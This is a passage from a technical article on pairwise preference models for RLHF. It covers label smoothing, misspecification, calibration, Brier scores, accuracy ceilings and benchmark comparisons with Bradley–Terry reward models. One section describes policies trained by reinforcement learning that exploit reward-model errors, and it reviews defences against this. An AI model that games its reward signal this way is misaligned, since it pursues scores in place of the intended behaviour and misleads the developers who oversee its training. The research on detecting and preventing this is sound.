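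$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(z)-\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-z) = -\ln\sigma(z)+\varepsilon z.$$

The last term penalises a large gap. For a pair with one label, the loss is lowest at an output of 0.9 instead of 1, so a model that memorises the pair does not become certain. Wang and colleagues call this a regularised Bradley–Terry loss, but it shares only the sigmoid with Bradley–Terry, since both logits depend on both responses.

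Smoothing also moves the population optimum, just as annotators' random mistakes do. At $p=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the optimum is $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$, so even unlimited data would not bring the model back to 0.7.

| Preference probability | Optimum with $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Excess cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.079 |

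The favourite stays the same, so accuracy can't reveal the shift. A developer can undo it by converting each output $q$ to $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. But a model trained on a finite sample may give outputs above 0.9 or below 0.1, which, when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula converts to values above 1 or below 0 that aren't probabilities.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) presents smoothing as protection against noisy labels and overfitting. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) interprets the smoothing weight as the rate at which labels flip, and adapts it to each sample. But if annotators click the wrong response 10% of the time, their errors lower a preference probability of 0.9 to 0.82, and smoothing by another 10% lowers it to 0.76. To recover 0.9, a developer can include the flip rate in the model's predicted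 probability of each label, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that people sometimes answer at random.

Label smoothing can still help when data are scarce or poor. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes a reward model for music, pretrained on pseudo-labels and then fine-tuned on real preferences. Smoothing the pseudo-labels raised its final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musicality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matched the request. The researchers also shortened the pretraining to 1.5 passes, which may explain part of the gain. According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss.

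### Model families that are too small

If a model family doesn't contain the preference probability, the fitted model converges with unlimited data to the member of the family with the smallest average KL divergence from that probability. The Bradley–Terry projection in the previous section is one example, but pairwise models can be misspecified too.

Consider a model that looks only at length. Its log-odds are $w\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the first response's extra length in hundreds of words and $w$ is the only parameter. Annotators prefer a response that is 100 words longer with probability 0.7, but one that is 300 words longer with probability only 0.6. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the best $w$ is 0.206, which gives outputs of 0.55 and 0.65. The model has learned that the larger difference is more attractive, which is the wrong way round. Its errors balance when weighted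 by length:

$$1\times(0.55-0.70)+3\times(0.65-0.60)=0.$$

The sampling matters here too: if the 100-word differences were ten times as common, the outputs would be 0.63 and 0.83.

Developers can choose a model family that is more flexible than a single score but more restricted than an arbitrary function. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) studies a bilinear family because scores have difficulty with cyclic preferences. For eight features, a linear score has 8 weights and an antisymmetric bilinear form has 28. The 20 extra weights add about 0.01 to the expected loss with 1,000 comparisons and 0.0001 with 100,000, by the $k/(2n)$ rule. The larger family predicts new comparisons better if it reduces the average divergence by more than this added loss.

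### How policy training finds the errors

Training a policy against a preference model rewards responses with high predicted probabilities, some of which are high by mistake. Suppose 1,000 responses are all as good as the current policy's answer, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest predicted probability among them will be about 0.66, although the true probability is 0.5. Reinforcement learning searches far more than 1,000 responses, and it moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the training data, where the model's errors are likely to be larger.

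*CMI-RewardBench* reports a recent example of such errors in a music model. During pretraining without smoothing, the model's loss on held-out pseudo-labels stayed stable while its loss on real preferences rose substantially. Its accuracy changed only slightly, so it had mainly become more confident where it was wrong. The researchers measured this without training a policy against the model.

In their 2024 experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning and scored them with a large model that served as the ground truth. When they trained against an ordinary reward model, the score eventually fell, within a few thousand steps, but it kept rising when they trained against the reward model with updated labels. They had selected both reward models at their lowest validation loss, so early stopping alone didn't prevent the policy from exploiting the ordinary one.

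The usual defence, a KL penalty, limits how far the policy moves but doesn't identify which predictions are unreliable. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three responses in which one unlucky label on a poor response causes DPO and several related methods to learn a bad policy. With probability of at least about 10%, the policy's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. For DPO, this happens at any strength of the KL penalty. Their example concerns policies trained directly on comparisons, but a separate preference model can make the same error.

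Ye and colleagues propose pessimism instead. They keep every candidate function whose predictions on the training pairs are close enough to those of the best fit, and judge each policy by the candidate least favourable to it. A policy can then gain little from responses on which the plausible candidates disagree. Their guarantee says that the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}\,\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

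where the coverage coefficient $\mathcal{C}$ compares candidates' disagreement on the target policy's responses with their disagreement on the training data. If $\mathcal{C}$ is 100, the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

They suspect that $\mathcal{C}$ is enormous for language models. The average KL divergence between two chatbots in the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, was 456.4. This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because $\mathcal{C}$ depends on disagreement between predictions, and a preference model can judge two policies' responses by the same features even if the policies rarely write the same text.

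As a practical remedy, they propose collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. They tested this over three rounds, using a second preference model to simulate annotators and retraining the first on all the data each time. The simulated annotators preferred the final policy 78% of the time over one trained on a fixed dataset with IPO, a relative of DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, the final policy's win rate against GPT-4 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the IPO policy. Because GPT-4 also rated the final policy higher, it is less likely that the policy had merely exploited the simulated annotators. The two policies also differed in training method, so fresh comparisons may not explain the whole gain.

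## How close trained models come to the preference probability

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the garlic response that mentions the smell, and a trained model gives that response a probability of 0.95. The model has picked the right response but given it the wrong probability. A model can come close to annotators' preferences in three ways. It can pick the response that most of them prefer. It can be calibrated, meaning that the responses it gives a probability of 0.8 win 80% of the time. Or it can give the right probability for each pair, which implies the other two. The theorem about cross-entropy guarantees this third kind of match, but most published results measure only how often the model picks the preferred response.

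### Accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration error

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, because its raw scores have no absolute meaning. The usual measures also apply to pairwise models. Let $q_i$ be the probability the model gives to the first response in held-out comparison $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if that response won and 0 if it lost.

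Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gave the winner a probability above one half. Log loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the held-out comparisons, and the Brier score is the average of $(q_i-c_i)^2$. To measure calibration error, the tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and computes

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar q_b-\bar c_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of comparisons in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number, $\bar q_b$ is the average prediction in the bin and $\bar c_b$ is the share of first responses that won. The order of the responses has to be random, since $\bar c_b$ would be 1 in every bin if the winner always came first. Small bins also exaggerate the error. With 100 comparisons in a bin and a true share of 0.7, even a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about 0.04.

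The table compares three models on a hypothetical test set in which all annotators agree on half the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the other half. All three models always identify the majority's favourite but give it different probabilities. The last column is the average squared distance between the model's probability and the true preference probability.

| Probability given to the favourite | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | Squared error per pair |
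|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 on unanimous pairs, 0.6 on split pairs | 80% | 0.337 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 on every pair | 80% | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.95 on every pair | 80% | 0.640 | 0.183 | 0.15 | 0.063 |

All three models have the same accuracy. Log loss and the Brier score rank them correctly, but a tester who saw only the second row couldn't tell that a better model was possible, because even the best possible model has some loss.

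### Why calibration is not enough

The model that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, because the favourite wins 80% of the time overall. But its output is 0.2 too low on every unanimous pair and 0.2 too high on all the others. A model that always outputs 0.5 is even less useful, yet it is also perfectly calibrated when the order of the responses is random.

The expected Brier score shows what calibration misses. Take all the pairs that receive the same prediction $q$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of their preference probabilities $p$. Then

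$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-c)^2\big] = (q-\bar p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big].$$

The first term is miscalibration. The second, the variance, measures how much the true probabilities differ among pairs for which the model gives the same prediction. The last term comes from disagreement among annotators. For the model that always predicts 0.8, the terms are 0, 0.04 and 0.12.

A tester with one label per pair can estimate the miscalibration and the sum of the other two terms, but not each of those two separately. A Brier score of 0.16 could therefore come from this model, which is wrong on every pair, or from a perfect model of annotators who split 80 to 20 on every pair.

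Recalibration has the same limit. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses histogram binning to correct the probabilities from published preference models, which it treats as potentially overconfident. This method groups pairs into bins by predicted probability, then replaces each prediction with the fraction of pairs in its bin in which the first response won. The correction, fitted on half of the data, brought predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies on the two datasets with reported results. But all pairs in a bin receive the same probability, even if their true preference probabilities differ.

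### Giving each pair to several annotators

A stronger test compares each prediction with the choices of many people who judged the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration this way for a collection of reward functions, each of which favours one response in every pair. The collection is perfectly "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair, the weighted share of functions that favour a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The paper measures departures from this by the average squared difference between the two shares. The same measure works for the output of a single pairwise preference model.

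A tester doesn't know the true preference probability $p$, only the share in a finite sample of annotators. Halpern and colleagues point out that using the sample share biases the error estimate. If $n$ annotators judge a pair independently, the measured squared error is too high by $p(1-p)/n$ on average. With ten annotators and $p = 0.7$, even a perfect model would appear to have an average squared error of 0.021.

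Two labels per pair are enough to remove this bias from the average. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the choices of two annotators drawn independently. Since $q-c$ and $q-c'$ each average $q-p$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-c)(q-c')\big] = (q-p)^2.$$

The product can be negative for a single pair, but its average over many pairs estimates the mean squared error. For the model that always gives the favourite a probability of 0.8, a test on 1,000 pairs with two labels each would give an estimate of about 0.04, with a standard error of 0.006. The test would therefore detect the model's error even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

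Finding out which predictions are wrong takes many more labels. If the preference probability is 0.8, the share of 100 annotators who choose the preferred response still has a standard error of 0.04.

### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate any model can be, because even a model that always picks the majority's favourite fails to match the annotators in the minority. Over a whole dataset, the highest attainable accuracy is

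$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big].$$

Developers usually don't know $p$, but they may know how often two annotators agree. If two randomly drawn annotators agree on a share $A$ of pairs, then

$$A \;\le\; \text{highest attainable accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling on accuracy equals the agreement rate $A$ when annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. It reaches its upper limit when every pair divides them in the same proportion. For example, if two annotators agree 75% of the time, the ceiling lies between 75% and 85%. A model with 78% accuracy on that dataset might be as accurate as possible or up to seven points below the ceiling.

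The accuracy ceiling also depends on how the tester labels the pairs. When 70% of annotators prefer a response, it wins a majority vote among three of them 78% of the time, so a model that picks it scores 78% against majority labels instead of 70% against single labels. Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree also raises the ceiling, but it removes the pairs for which a probability is more informative than a single label.

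### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues compared preference models with a reward model on the summarisation data described earlier. They trained preference models with 110 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on the 92,820 comparisons. Larger models were more accurate on the test set, though going from 3 to 11 billion parameters improved accuracy relatively little. A reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same comparisons, reached a peak test accuracy of about 0.76, compared with about 0.78 for the preference model of the same size.

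This two-point difference is small. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, a test set would need about 3,500 comparisons for the difference to equal two standard errors, and fewer if the models tended to make the same mistakes. Both figures are also the highest points on test curves, so each slightly overstates the model's performance.

The test set contained only high-confidence comparisons, so the maximum achievable accuracy was probably higher than on ordinary comparisons, and an accuracy of 0.78 may leave considerable room for improvement. It is also weak evidence of how the models handle pairs that divide annotators, where the preference probability is closest to 0.5.

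Accuracy doesn't measure how close the predicted probabilities are to the true ones, but Munos and colleagues used those predictions to train policies. Before the KL penalty, their update reinforces a response in proportion to its predicted probability of winning minus one half. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model outputs 0.9, this difference is 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the reinforcement is twice as strong. An overconfident model can therefore change how far the policy moves even if its accuracy is perfect.

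### Later comparisons with reward models

In a more recent comparison, the pairwise model has almost no overall advantage. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists results for a pairwise model based on the PairRM design and a Bradley–Terry reward model, both with 27 billion parameters and both from DeepSeek's reproduction of earlier methods.

| Benchmark | Pairwise model | Bradley–Terry reward model |
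|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.1 | 81.7 |
| PPE-P (human preferences) | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| PPE-C (correctness of answers) | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| RMB | 58.2 | 57.9 |
| Average of all four | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| Average without RewardBench | 62.9 | 64.3 |

The paper gives the second average because RewardBench has known problems with data contamination, meaning that test examples have ended up in training data. Without RewardBench, the reward model is ahead. It also leads by 2.5 points on PPE-P, the benchmark in the table closest to what a preference model is meant to predict. The two models may not have been trained on the same data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading both responses together.

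Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, report that their General Preference Model consistently outperformed a Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench. Its ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain this, because RewardBench mostly has one pair of responses per prompt, and a Bradley–Terry model can in principle reproduce any preference probability for a single pair. Any advantage on this kind of benchmark must come from something else, such as how easily the network learns from the data. A benchmark that tests the extra flexibility of a pairwise model needs at least three responses to the same prompt and human comparisons among all of them.

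Many newer pairwise models also write out their reasoning, which can improve results whether or not the model sees both responses. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a generative model on the same data, starting from Qwen3-8B. The generative model writes criteria for a prompt and scores each response separately, so neither model compares two responses directly. The generative model was less accurate than the reward model on RewardBench (84.3% against 86.3%) but more accurate on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the responses (78.7% against 70.3%). Since a generative model can beat a conventional reward model by eight points without pairwise input, a reasoning judge that beats a reward model doesn't show that pairwise input helped.

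The same experiment shows that accuracy can be a poor predictor of usefulness. Jian and colleagues had each model choose the best of eight responses written by Qwen3-4B. On AlpacaEval, the responses chosen by the reward model beat a reference chatbot's responses 14.7% of the time, hardly more than the 14.2% for responses picked at random. The generative model's choices won 20.0% of the time, despite its lower accuracy on RewardBench. The reward model did help on other tasks, including a ten-point gain in following precise instructions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance when it is used to select responses or train a policy.

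### Measuring the probabilities

Halpern and colleagues report that their ensembles had a lower squared error per pair than the theoretically best single reward function, but this doesn't show that the ensembles' probabilities are accurate. They count a single function as favouring one response outright, so it predicts 0 or 1 for every pair. When annotators split 70 to 30, that prediction has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have an error of 0.04.

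*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) measured the error more directly, on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair under randomly chosen personas. The researchers used a language model because most existing datasets have too few annotators per pair for reliable probabilities. The results therefore show how well a model can learn the distribution of Gemini's verdicts, which may differ from that of human preferences.

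Three versions of Gemma-2-9B were trained to compare two responses and write the probability that one is preferred to the other. One had supervised training on 5,000 pairs, each labelled with the share of ten votes that favoured one response. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The reward for one was based on the Brier score, and the reward for the other was the logarithm of the probability given to the observed vote, which is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The penalty for extreme mistakes was capped.

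They also tested the original model's logits for "A" and "B", with and without temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen on separate data. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a logit of 2 into 1 and a probability of 0.88 into 0.73.

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Agreement with the majority | Calibration error | Squared error from the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.116 |
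| Logits with temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Supervised training on vote shares | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.093 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.076 |

Temperature scaling reduced the squared error by more than a quarter without changing the agreement rate, so overconfidence accounted for much of the original model's error. It also gave the lowest calibration error in the table, but the model trained with the Brier reward was closer to the vote share on average. Choosing between the two by calibration error would therefore select the model with less accurate probabilities.

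The calibration figures may measure agreement with the majority verdict rather than with the individual votes. On any pair, the squared error averaged over all ten votes exceeds the squared error from the vote share by an amount that depends only on the votes, so the difference should be the same for every model. In the published results, however, the Brier score exceeds the squared error by 0.018 to 0.039, depending on the method, so Li and colleagues probably calculated the Brier score against the majority verdict. If they did the same for calibration error, a model whose probabilities matched the vote shares exactly would look underconfident.

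Even the best model's probabilities were far from exact. Its squared error was 0.076, and sampling noise in ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of that. The remaining root-mean-square error is between 0.23 and 0.28, roughly the error of answering 0.5 when the truth is 0.75. Part of the error can be detected without any votes. The model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair should sum to one, but the sum was off by 0.10 on average, so the average error over both orders must be at least 0.05.

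The Brier reward also beat the logarithmic reward, although both have their optimum at the true probability. Li and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic reward's heavy penalties make training less stable. The test also uses squared error, which slightly favours the Brier reward, but the model trained with that reward also agreed with the majority more often. This result doesn't show that cross-entropy is a poor choice for an ordinary preference model, which adjusts a logit directly instead of learning by trial and error which number to write. Li and colleagues didn't test such a model trained on the same binary votes.

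With the same total number of votes, both versions trained by reinforcement learning came closer to the vote shares than the supervised version did. This fits the earlier estimate that a network usually learns more from new pairs than from repeated labels, but the training methods also differed.

Li and colleagues tested models on 1,000 comparisons from PandaLM, each judged by three human experts. They treated the majority vote as the truth and reported only how well the models' verdicts matched it. The model trained with the Brier reward matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Three votes per pair would have been enough to estimate the average squared error from the human preference probability, by multiplying the model's errors against two annotators' votes.

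None of these experiments measures how far the predicted probability of an ordinary pairwise preference model, trained by cross-entropy on human choices, is from the preference probability on each pair. There is good evidence that such models pick the preferred response well above chance, but the evidence about their probabilities is indirect.
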